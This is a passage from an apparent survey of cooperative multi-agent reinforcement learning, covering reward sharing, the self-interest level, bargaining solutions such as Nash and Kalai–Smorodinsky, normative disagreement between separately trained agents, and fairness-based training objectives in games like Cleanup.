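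Ordinary learning algorithms found good contracts in simple games but struggled in Cleanup and the harvesting game, because agents cannot judge a contract until they have learned how to act under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents on randomly chosen contracts for the first nine-tenths of training, then let them learn what to propose and accept. These agents generally achieved higher welfare than selfish learners or agents that could give gifts. They often did better than a central controller trained to maximise total reward, because the controller had to search through a very large number of joint actions.

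The theorem assumes that agents can work out what a contract is worth. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a principal, such as an insurer, that pays another agent to act differently while both are still learning. The principal first experiments to find which payments change the agent's behaviour, then uses them to steer it. Under mild assumptions about how the agent learns and explores, average welfare approaches the best possible level. The principal doesn't need a signed agreement, but it must have the money to make the payments.

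### What each method takes for granted

| Method | What it needs | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion and social value orientation | Agents that see one another's rewards, and designers willing to change what their agents want | Selfish co-players, especially when the others rely on guilt |
| Tit-for-tat | Repeated meetings and a way to recognise defection | A co-player that cares little about the future |
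| LOLA | A model of how the co-player learns, and preferably its parameters | A co-player that learns differently |
| Shaping over many updates | A co-player that keeps learning from the interaction | A shaper that gains more from exploitation |
| Gifts and learned incentives | Spare reward to give away | Promises that nobody has to keep |
| DRIVE | Honest reports of rewards | False reports |
| Punishment | A way to recognise defection, and agents willing to pay for fines | Agents that leave punishment to others |
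| Contracts | Observable actions, transferable reward and enforcement | Several competing proposers, or breaches that nobody can detect |

Some of these requirements fit badly with a model whose agents may serve separate owners. A researcher who can build guilt into every agent could instead make them all maximise the group's total reward, which would remove the dilemma. The same objection applies to DRIVE and the built-in punishment rule, because their agents follow the scheme without choosing to. It applies less to LOLA and contracts. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, an agent earned more by adopting LOLA whether or not its co-player did, and agents can refuse contracts that would make them worse off.

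Hughes and colleagues reply that they also want to find which individual tendencies lead human groups to cooperate, and that training agents on the group's total reward would build in the cooperation they want to explain. They checked their model against the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but most people give between 10 and 50 per cent. In a version with apples, selfish agents never learned to give, while guilty agents gave away some of their own. Envious agents destroyed a richer co-player's apples although they gained nothing by it.

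This is a good defence of inequity aversion as a model of human cooperation, but it is less convincing for their other aim of building agents that handle complex tasks with others in a human-like way. If separate owners each design an agent for Cleanup, an owner can leave out guilt so that their agent harvests while the others clean. Whether to install guilt is then a social dilemma among the owners.

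## Can a mixed-motive problem be turned into a team game by adding up the rewards?

In the prisoner's dilemma, adding up the rewards works. If a researcher gives both agents the sum of their rewards, the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Defect | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating now gives an agent 6 rather than 5 if the other agent cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. The same change makes cooperation dominant in any game where switching to cooperation always raises the group's total, even if it lowers the agent's own reward. The agents then have a single joint value to maximise, and a researcher can train them with any method for team games.

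### How much sharing is enough?

The agents don't have to share everything. Suppose each keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other agent. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 and defecting earns 5s. Against a defector, cooperating earns 5(1 − s) and defecting earns 1. Defecting is therefore never better if s is at most 0.6, although at exactly 0.6 an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 either way. If s is between 0.6 and 0.8, the game becomes Chicken.

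Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call this threshold the self-interest level of a game. It is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation is still dominant. With n agents, each divides what it gives up equally among the others, so agent i receives

rᵢ′ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) Σ rⱼ,

where the sum runs over its co-players. If s is 1/n, every agent receives the group's average reward, which makes the game a team game. The self-interest level can't be lower than this in a game where cooperation always raises the total. It doesn't change if every agent's rewards double, or if the agents repeat the game a known number of times.

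The level usually falls as groups grow. In one family of games, a cooperator gives up 1 and its co-players gain 3 in total. The table shows how much each agent can keep.

| Number of agents | Fully shared reward | Self-interest level | Level if agents share only with one neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

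The last column applies to agents in a ring, where each agent's cooperation benefits only the next one along. An agent can give a quarter of its reward to the one neighbour whose choice affects it, whatever the ring's size. If cooperation benefits everyone equally, an agent can't keep more of its reward by choosing whom to share it with. In the seven-player public goods game described earlier, the self-interest level equals the fraction of a token that its contributor gets back, about 0.23.

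### Estimating the threshold by training agents

Nobody can calculate the self-interest level of Cleanup or Commons Harvest by hand. In 2025, Willis and colleagues estimated it for seven agents in each game. They

1. trained agents on their own rewards until they had learned selfish policies,
2. continued the training while lowering s in steps, ending with a fully shared reward, and
3. took the largest s at which the collective return was not statistically worse than the best one they measured.

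They deliberately started from selfish policies. If agents that have already learned to be selfish start cooperating at some value of s, selfishness is probably no longer a stable outcome at that value. The table gives the average collective return over five training runs.

| Share kept | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |
| Cleanup | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 |

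The estimates were between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. An agent that keeps 0.29 of its own reward gives that reward two and a half times the weight of any one co-player's. Sharing slightly lowered the return in the mushroom game, which turned out not to be a social dilemma.

These boundaries are rough because they come from only five runs, and they depend on where training starts. Agents that had practised alone, and so had not yet learned to be selfish towards others, also became cooperative when they kept slightly more of their reward than the estimated level, though they took longer. The method therefore measures how much sharing it takes to make an already selfish group cooperate, and a group that starts afresh may need less.

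### Splitting a game into a shared part and a competitive part

Any two-player game is the sum of a team game and a zero-sum game. Let A be the table of the first agent's payoffs and B the table of the second's. In the team game both agents receive (A + B)/2. In the zero-sum game the first agent receives (A − B)/2 and the second receives the same amount with the opposite sign. Adding the two games gives back A and B. For the prisoner's dilemma, with the first agent's move listed first:

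| Moves | Payoffs | Team part, for each agent | Zero-sum part, for the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cooperation is dominant in the team part and defection is dominant in the zero-sum part. Training both agents on the sum of rewards keeps the first part and discards the second. Partial sharing shrinks the second part, because

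sA + (1 − s)B = (A + B)/2 + (2s − 1)(A − B)/2.

At the self-interest level of 0.6, one-fifth of the competitive part remains. An agent that defects against a cooperator then receives 2.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 3, the same as it would get by cooperating.

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai used this split in 2013 to define the cooperative–competitive value, or coco value, for players who can make binding agreements and pay each other. Each player starts with the best payoff in the team part. The first player then adds the minimax value of the zero-sum part, which is the most it can guarantee itself there, and the second player subtracts it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best team payoff is 3 and the zero-sum part is worth 0 when both defect, so the coco value is 3 for each player.

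The calculation is more informative when the players' payoffs differ. Suppose the first agent's payoffs double to 10, 6, 2 and 0. The highest total is now 10, when the first agent defects and the second cooperates, whereas mutual cooperation gives only 6 + 3 = 9. The best team payoff is half of that highest total, or 5. In the zero-sum part, both agents again do best to defect, which gives the first agent (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The coco value is therefore 5.5 for the first agent and 4.5 for the second. They can reach it if the first agent defects, collects 10 and pays the second 4.5. Agents trained on the sum of the rewards would learn the same moves, but the second would get nothing unless someone arranged the payment.

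In 2013 Sodomka and colleagues extended the coco value to Markov games with an algorithm called Coco-Q. The coco value is difficult to extend to more than two players because a zero-sum game with three players has no single minimax value, since two of them can team up against the third. This problem remains even though each agent's reward is still the group average plus a deviation from it, and the deviations still add up to zero.

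### Problems that remain after adding up

Giving every agent the total reward removes the conflict between them, but they may still fail to coordinate. In the stag hunt described earlier, the total is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 4 if only one hunts stag. Even when each agent receives this total, it is an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, as well as for both to hunt stag. Sharing helps because an agent should now hunt stag if its partner does so more than a third of the time, instead of more than two-thirds. But two agents that each expect the other to hunt hare will still hunt hare.

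Willis and colleagues built a three-player game, Too Many Cooks in Prison, in which the best outcome requires one agent to defect. They compare it to paying taxes when the government has only a few worthwhile projects and would waste any extra money.

| Number of defectors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cooperator gets | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | – |
| Each defector gets | – | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

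If all three agents receive the total reward, each does best when exactly one of them defects, no matter which. That leaves three equally good equilibria and no way to choose among them. If each agent defects independently with probability p, the expected total is 6 + 3p − 9p², which is at most 6.25. Equal sharing can't solve this, because it treats the agents alike. Willis and colleagues found unequal transfers that make the right moves dominant, but the agents must decide beforehand who will defect, and each can keep only 3/11 of its own reward.

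### When sharing everything earns less

If agents could always find the best joint policy, training them on the total reward would give the highest total. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) tested this in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, using Cleanup with six agents in three teams of two, each agent trained separately with PPO. Each agent's reward was a weighted mixture of its own reward, its team's average and the average of all six, and the weights were its "credo". All agents in a run had the same credo, and the experiment covered 21 credos with eight random seeds for each.

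| Weight on own reward | Weight on team | Weight on all six | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 230.3 |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 305.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 299.4 |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 249.8 |

Purely selfish agents earned the least of all 21 combinations. But agents with a fully shared reward earned a quarter less than agents that gave their own reward an extra 20 per cent. The mixtures only redistribute what the agents collect, so the averages are comparable.

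The difference came from how the agents divided the work. With a fully shared reward, four agents usually cleaned the river and two picked apples, collecting just over 700 each. When agents put 20 per cent of the weight on their own reward, two cleaned and four picked, and each picker collected about 600 in the run that Radke and colleagues describe. That would average 400 per agent across all six, well above the reported 305.5, so some of the eight runs probably went less well.

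With 80 per cent on the team, two of the three teams each settled on one river cleaner and one apple picker, while both members of the third team picked apples. With 60 per cent, only one team divided the work properly. An agent on another team tried to pick as well as clean, and the river had too few cleaners to support the pickers.

Radke and colleagues explain the poor result under full sharing as a credit assignment problem. A cleaner receives a sixth of every apple that the two pickers collect, so it already has a steady income and little reason to try picking. If it does pick an apple, it gets the same sixth as when someone else picks one. If each agent instead puts 20 per cent of the weight on its own reward and shares the rest, an apple it picks itself is worth 0.2 + 0.8/6 ≈ 0.33, two and a half times the 0.13 it gets when another agent picks one. This makes the agent's own success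 easier to detect. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can more easily identify which of its actions earned a reward when other agents affect that reward less.

Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, add that the problem grows with the size of the group. If each agent has a 10 per cent chance of picking an apple at a given step, a group of six sharing its rewards gets at least one apple in 47 per cent of steps, and a group of 50 in 99 per cent. Each apple also becomes a smaller part of the shared reward. In a very large group, every agent therefore receives a small, almost constant reward whatever it does. Scaling up the reward wouldn't help, because that would also amplify the noise from teammates.

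This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment didn't measure credit assignment separately. It fits the fact that the agents with a fully shared reward would themselves have gained from the better division of labour. The total reward was the right measure of success but a poor signal for independent learners. The experiment didn't include value decomposition, COMA or other methods designed for credit assignment.

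### Later evidence on partial sharing

Radke (2023) reports in his doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems*, that two teams of three and three teams of two each earned 33 per cent more in Cleanup than one team of six. The team of six didn't always fail in the same way, since in two of its eight runs three agents cleaned and three picked. With three teams of two, the average was higher but the outcome was less fair, because the team with two pickers relied on the other teams to clean.

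Willis and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they trained new groups of seven without gradually reducing s, groups with s set to the self-interest level did better than groups with a fully shared reward, in both Cleanup and Commons Harvest. In Commons Harvest, the agents with a fully shared reward were so inefficient that all seven would have earned more if one had harvested the way it had learned to when alone while the other six stood in an empty corner.

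The two groups also found similar amounts of sharing. On the same scale, Radke and colleagues' best agents kept a third of their own reward, and the other group's estimate for Cleanup with seven agents was between 0.25 and 0.29. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Cleanup and other games in faster software and again found the best Cleanup return with partial sharing, when a co-player's reward counted half as much as an agent's own. This replication is not fully independent, because three of the paper's authors also worked on the self-interest level.

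Results differ in other games. In Gift Refinement, where a token becomes more valuable when an agent gives it away, Guo and colleagues found that agents needed a fully shared reward. The Overcooked chefs described earlier also did far better when they shared every reward.

Full sharing also worked in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Radke and colleagues ran with 25 agents in five teams. A cooperator gave up 1 unit of reward to give its partner 5, and each agent could see which team its partner belonged to. Agents that shared rewards with everyone learned to cooperate with everyone, which is the best possible result, so partial sharing could not do better. In this game, each agent has only two actions, and the agents don't have to work out who should clean.

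More surprisingly, almost all the agents that shared rewards only within their teams also cooperated with members of other teams, although doing so lowered their own team's total reward by 1 in any one round. Radke and colleagues suggest that the agents learned a general habit of cooperating because they were often rewarded for cooperating with teammates. If so, agents that learned to distinguish teammates from others better might lose the habit. The habit weakened when cooperating lowered the reward by 3 instead of 1.

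Since the best mixture depends on the game, Radke and Tilbury tried letting agents find their own. Each agent had one policy for acting and another that adjusted its mixture weights every few episodes. In preliminary Cleanup experiments, agents that started with a poor mixture moved to a better one and received more reward. An agent that puts less of its reward into the common pool also draws less from it. But a successful apple picker would still gain in the short run by withdrawing from the pool, which would leave the cleaners without reward, so it is unclear whether such an arrangement would last.

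### What adding up takes for granted

Adding up the rewards requires someone who can set every agent's reward. If separate owners each decide whether to train on the sum, they face the same dilemma as with guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained on the sum cooperates and one trained on its own reward defects, so the owners' choice has the same payoffs as the original game. Radke and colleagues note that full reward sharing may be impossible among agents from different manufacturers, or in groups that mix people with AI agents.

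Willis and colleagues avoid this problem by treating sharing as a binding contract. Like the contracts described earlier, it requires enforcement and a currency that all the agents value equally. Agents may still refuse to sign. In Chicken, for example, a player who thinks the other will swerve expects to get 4 by driving on, but would get only 3 under the contract.

It also matters whether rewards are actually transferred between agents. After training with shared rewards, one of Willis and colleagues' Cleanup agents cleaned full-time and picked no apples. That agent's owner receives part of the harvest if the sharing is a payment, but nothing if it is only a training signal. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, object that maximising a sum can require extreme sacrifices, such as a healthy person giving a kidney to a stranger who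 would gain more than the donor would lose.

They propose that agents add up the logarithms of their values instead, which heavily penalises leaving anyone with very little. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1, an agent using ordinary rewards must give its co-player's reward two-thirds of the weight of its own before mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. With logarithms, a weight of 0.29 is enough. Whereas a plain sum depends on the agents' units, a sum of logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as the Nash product, so the result again depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every payoff, for instance, raises the required weight from 0.29 to 0.55.

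Finally, the total should include everyone the agents can affect. Adding up the rewards of the two sellers discussed earlier would stop them from undercutting each other, but their customers would pay more.

### Are team games about cooperation at all?

Downes and colleagues argue that research with shared rewards studies coordination, and that "cooperation is only interesting when defection pays". A shared objective removes the conflict between individual and group interests that makes cooperation difficult. They want developers to train language models in mixed-motive games, since a model trained only on shared rewards has had no practice with partners whose interests conflict with its own.

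They are right about the incentives. An agent that receives the total reward can't gain at the group's expense, and a method that works for such agents may fail completely once their rewards differ. Willis and colleagues make a similar distinction. They don't count a game as a social dilemma if the players fail only because they can't coordinate, and they treat Too Many Cooks in Prison as a dilemma combined with a coordination game.

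The same game also supports a reply to Downes and colleagues. Once its players have agreed to share everything, none of them has a reason to cheat, but they still need to settle who does what. People who sign a contract or form a company are in the same position. If cooperation means achieving something together that nobody could achieve alone, then settling who does what is part of cooperation, and it can be the harder part. In Cleanup, agents with no conflict of interest still earned a quarter less than the best group.

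The boundary is also hard to apply to agents' behaviour. In Radke and colleagues' runs with 80 per cent weight on the team, the third team picked apples and left the cleaning to others. Defecting therefore earned more reward, so the cleaners were cooperating by Downes and colleagues' standard. With a fully shared reward, the cleaners were only coordinating, even though in both cases they spent the episode clearing waste from a river so that other agents could pick apples.

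## What if the agents disagree about which cooperative outcome is best?

Many real problems have several cooperative outcomes, and the parties prefer different ones. Two companies may both gain from a trade but want different prices, and governments that all want to limit climate change may disagree about who should pay. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, it is easy to agree on what cooperation means, because the outcome in which both players get 3 has the highest sum, minimum and product of payoffs. The Coin Game is similar, since both agents do well if each collects only coins of its own colour.

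### Two good outcomes and no agreement

Suppose two agents each choose plan A or plan B, and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria, but the first agent prefers A and the second prefers B. A designer who maximises the sum of rewards will train an agent to play A, because the sum is 6 for A and 5 for B. A designer who maximises the minimum reward or the Nash product will train an agent to play B, because the minimum is 1 for A and 2.5 for B, and the product is 5 for A and 6.25 for B. If an agent that plays A meets one that plays B, both get 0, which is less than either would get from the matching outcome it likes less.

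Neither agent gains from the mismatch, so neither has defected. The game is therefore not a social dilemma, and it has no temptation to defect that a designer could remove.

### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) studies how two rational people should share the gains from working together. A bargaining problem has a set of possible outcomes and a disagreement point (d₁, d₂), which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. Nash allowed the two people to choose between outcomes at random. In the example, if both agents can see the same random draw, they can play A with probability p and B otherwise. Their expected rewards are then 2.5 + 2.5p and 2.5 − 1.5p.

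The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two expected rewards. In the example, both disagreement values are 0 and the product is highest when p is one-third, which gives (3.33, 2). The Nash product therefore selects B only if the agents have to settle on a single plan.

Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets four conditions:

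1. No available outcome is better for both.
2. Changing the units or the zero point of one person's rewards does not change the choice.
3. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both gain equally.
4. Removing outcomes that the two would not have chosen does not change the choice.

The example shows how the proof works. Multiplying the first agent's rewards by 0.3 and the second's by 0.5 turns (3.33, 2) into (1, 1). A becomes (1.5, 0.5) and B becomes (0.75, 1.25), so the rewards in any available outcome now add up to at most 2. A larger problem containing every pair of non-negative rewards that add up to at most 2 is symmetric between the agents, so the first and third conditions select (1, 1). The rescaled problem contains only some of these outcomes, but (1, 1) is among them, so it is still the solution by the fourth condition. Undoing the change of units then gives (3.33, 2) as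 the solution to the original problem, by the second condition.

The Nash solution can lower the agents' total gain. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter their belongings. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack a ball worth 2 to Bill but 1 to Jack. Bill gains 12 from the whole exchange and Jack gains 5, for a total of 17. If Bill kept the ball, they would gain 14 and 4, for a total of 18.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the fourth condition with a requirement that nobody lose when better outcomes become available. The new set of conditions also has a unique solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the example, that fraction is about 73 per cent.

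| Principle | Chance of playing A | Expected rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 100% | 5, 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 45% | 3.64, 1.82 |
| Nash product | 33% | 3.33, 2 |
| Egalitarian minimum | 0% | 2.5, 2.5 |

A better learning algorithm cannot settle which row is right because, as Garrido-Merchán puts it, this is a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser. He adds that designers must also specify what each agent gets if cooperation fails, which they usually leave implicit. For example, if the first agent could get 2 on its own instead of 0, the Nash solution would move from (3.33, 2) to (4.33, 1.4).

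Payments can remove the disagreement. If both agents value money equally, they can choose A and have the first agent pay 2 to the second. Each then has 3, which is the best available outcome by the sum, the minimum and the product. This requires an enforceable agreement, like the contracts described earlier.

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also derived a solution from a model of the negotiation itself. In a later model by Ariel Rubinstein, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, which is multiplied by a factor δ below 1 after each refusal. In equilibrium, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the sum, which is two-thirds if δ is 0.5 and almost exactly half if δ is 0.99. The split therefore approaches the Nash solution as δ approaches 1, that is, as the players become more patient. Garrido-Merchán notes that training cannot remove the first proposer's advantage,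 because it comes from the rules of the negotiation.

### What happens when separately trained agents meet

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues consider designers who train their agents separately and then let them interact. They call a game a bargaining problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. Normative disagreement arises when the designers use welfare functions that are maximised by incompatible outcomes.

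If a welfare function is required to be impartial, swapping the players' rewards must not change the score. This rules out some demands. Suppose two equilibria give rewards of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player does slightly better in the second equilibrium, but no impartial welfare function can favour it. Swapping the rewards in (15, 10) gives (10, 15), which has the same score and is better for both players than (1, 11).

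Impartiality also resolves disagreements in symmetric games. If the equilibria pay (3, 2) and (2, 3), a coin toss visible to both players gives each an expected 2.5, which is acceptable under every impartial welfare function. Stastny and colleagues therefore concentrated on asymmetric games such as the one above. In their version, the agents play repeatedly and receive (4, 1) if both choose A, (2, 2) if both choose B and nothing if their choices differ.

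Some agents learned with LOLA, which has no explicit welfare function. Others used a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat in which the cooperative policy maximises a welfare function chosen by the designer. For some of these agents, that function was the sum of rewards, and for others it was the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

An earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, reports the average rewards per round over 40 pairings of each kind.

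| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, separate, both maximise the sum | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, separate, both penalise inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The tit-for-tat agents failed completely when they followed different principles. Separately trained LOLA agents lost about half their reward even though nobody had given them different principles. Some training runs settled on A, some on B and some on alternating between the two, so agents from different runs were often incompatible. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained LOLA agents still cooperated.

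Stastny and colleagues also designed a bargaining version of the Coin Game. Two coins appear at a time: a joint coin, which both agents must step onto together to collect, and a coloured coin, which only the agent of the matching colour can take. Always collecting the joint coin gives the highest total reward but favours one agent. A designer who cares about equality would sometimes let the other agent take its coloured coin.

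The researchers scored each pair of tit-for-tat agents from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best result by either principle. Separately trained pairs scored 0.82 if both maximised the sum and 0.95 if both penalised inequality. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 when the disadvantaged agent penalised inequality and 0.92 when it maximised the sum. A likely reason is that only the disadvantaged agent has any use for the extra coins. If it takes them for the sake of equality, a partner that maximises the sum mistakes this for defection and punishes it. If the disadvantaged agent maximises the sum instead, it leaves the coins alone, so its partner has no reason to punish it.

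### Flexible agents and the price of flexibility

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Their version of tit-for-tat has a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. The agent

1. starts with one welfare function from its list,
2. checks whether a partner that behaves unexpectedly is following another welfare function on the list,
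3. if so, picks again at random from the list, and
4. punishes the partner only if its behaviour looks like defection.

In the repeated game with plans A and B, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. In the bargaining Coin Game, the score rose from 0.12 to either 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent became flexible.

But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. In the draft, the agents announce their lists before they play. If the lists overlap, the agents pick one of the shared welfare functions at random. The table gives the rewards when each agent either insists on the principle that favours it or accepts both.

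| | Second insists on equality | Second accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| First insists on the sum | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken, so when both are flexible, either can gain by becoming stubborn.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can avoid this trade-off. If the second agent's policy gave a stubborn partner more than 2, the first agent in a pair that had settled on equality could gain by becoming stubborn, so the pair would not be in equilibrium. For the same reason, a stubborn second agent can get at most 1. Two stubborn agents with unexploitable policies can therefore expect at most 2 and 1 respectively. They could achieve this by playing A in a third of rounds, B in another third and mismatching in the rest, for a total of 3, compared with 5 for A and 4 for B. The limit holds even if the agents can communicate.

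The experiments are small, with two players who know each other's rewards, two welfare functions and a hand-written rule for switching between them. In the published version, some agents trained to maximise the sum of rewards learned the equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. The total failure of mixed pairs was therefore observed only among agents that had learned the intended principle.

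Language models may have a similar weakness. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and agents that calculated the statistically best trade. The calculating agents often rejected offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers. Total gains could look similar despite these differences, so a high total does not show that an agent bargains well for its owner.

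Sometimes a convention makes bargaining unnecessary. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a game in which two players sit at a board and each assigns every disk to themselves or the other player. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Five disks give 32 equilibria, many of which favour one player. An obvious rule is to give each disk to the nearer player. The model GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a player that followed this rule.

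### Why team agents don't have this problem

Agents in a team game cannot have a normative disagreement because every sensible welfare function ranks joint policies in the same order. They can still fail to coordinate, as in the penalty game, but neither designer has a reason to prefer one of that game's two best equilibria to the other, so a convention that selects either one is enough.

Agents that share a reward also lose nothing by being flexible. In the draft by Stastny and colleagues, two such agents announce which actions they are willing to play, and then pick at random from those they have in common. An agent that accepts every action always gets the full reward, whatever its partner announces, while one that insists on a single action sometimes gets nothing and never gets more. A designer can therefore make team agents as accommodating as possible without exposing them to exploitation.

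### Training agents to be fair

Some researchers build fairness into what the agents maximise. Xu and colleagues use proportional fairness, which engineers developed for sharing capacity in telecommunications networks. An outcome is proportionally fair if, for a switch to any other outcome, the agents' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. In the example with plans A and B, (3.33, 2) is proportionally fair. Moving to (5, 1) gives changes of +50 and −50 per cent, and moving to (2.5, 2.5) gives −25 and +25 per cent, so both sums are zero.

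Xu and colleagues' agents add up logarithms because the proportionally fair outcome is the one with the highest sum of logarithms. In a two-player game, each agent maximises

log r₁ + α log r₂,

where r₁ is its own reward, r₂ is its co-player's and α is its degree of altruism. With the usual letters for the payoffs of a social dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if

α ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S).

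In a stag hunt, T is no larger than R, so no altruism is needed. All payoffs must be positive, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma with S = 0.

The condition does not guarantee that agents will cooperate. In the earlier example with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1, mutual defection also remains an equilibrium until α exceeds about 0.63. If α is between 0.29 and 0.63, the game is like a stag hunt, and two agents that start by defecting have no reason to stop.

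For Markov games, Xu and colleagues replace the payoffs with each agent's expected discounted return from the start of the episode. They then derive an actor-critic method, in which an agent judges a joint action by

Σⱼ cᵢ(j) Aⱼ(s, a) / Vⱼ(s₀).

Here Aⱼ is how much better than expected the action is for agent j, Vⱼ(s₀) is that agent's expected return, and cᵢ(j) is 1 for the agent itself and α for the others. Dividing by Vⱼ(s₀) gives more weight to agents that expect low returns. An extra apple counts ten times as much for an agent that expects 2 apples as for one that expects 20. The Fair MAA2C algorithm applies this formula directly, while Fair MAPPO inserts it into multi-agent PPO.

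They tested both in Cleanup with seven agents. With α at 1, agents trained by Fair MAPPO collected about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. Agents trained on the plain sum of rewards collected about 40. Only two of them harvested, while the rest cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8.

The fair agents also had the higher total, so this result does not show that fairness is better than a high total. The agents trained on the sum had failed to maximise it. Xu and colleagues blame rewards that an agent receives whatever it does, which is the same credit assignment problem that Radke and colleagues suspected. Consistent with this, Fair MAPPO did best with α at 0.7 and worst with α at 1, when every agent has the same objective.

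The test was also easy. Training lasted only 300,000 steps, compared with 40 million in Gathering, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that apples grew back too fast for seven agents to create real scarcity. Fair MAA2C was unstable, and neither algorithm has a proof of convergence.

α-fairness lets the designer choose how much equality matters by setting a parameter, α. The objective is the sum of the agents' returns when α is 0 and the sum of the logarithms of their returns when α is 1. As α grows without limit, the objective approaches maximising the lowest return. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) applies α-fairness to Markov games in which agents have separate rewards.

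Dong, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, instead add together three objectives: an agent's own return, the group's average reward, and a penalty for inequality. The penalty is the average squared gap between each agent's reward and the group's average, and it applies at every step. If two agents take turns picking one apple per step, they finish equal, but they still incur a penalty of 0.25 at each step because each agent's reward is 0.5 away from the average.

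Agents can join a federation, which trains shared policies for the second and third objectives. Training then pulls each member's policy towards the shared ones. In another version, agents form local groups and exchange policy parameters or gradients directly. In Cleanup and a harvesting game with three or five agents, both versions achieved higher collective returns than the other methods compared. They also divided rewards about as evenly as an earlier method with compulsory membership. In a scheduling game with one resource, some other methods were fairer.

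Dong and colleagues found that in three resource-sharing games, agents that stayed out of the federation earned less than members. Self-interested owners may therefore want to join, although the experiments did not measure how easily outsiders could exploit members.

All of these methods require the owners to accept the same principle. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) treats agreement with the Nash solution as a core requirement for a trustworthy negotiating agent. A common standard like this would prevent mismatches, but the choice of standard affects how much each owner gets. In the example with plans A and B, the first agent's owner gets 5 under the sum and 3.33 under the Nash solution, while the second agent's owner gets 1 under the sum and 2 under the Nash solution. The first owner therefore has a reason to argue for the sum, and the second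 for the Nash solution.

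## Does learned cooperation survive partners the agents have never met?

Agents that cooperate well with their training partners may fail with strangers. In a team game, a stranger has the same goal but may have learned a different way to reach it. In a mixed-motive game, the stranger's goal is also uncertain, so an agent has to work with cooperative partners while resisting exploitation by others.

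Zero-shot coordination means cooperating in a team game with a partner the agent has never practised with. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) specifies that the partner comes from a separate run of the same learning algorithm. In ad hoc teamwork, the partner may have learned in some other way and may be a person.

### Why agents invent private conventions

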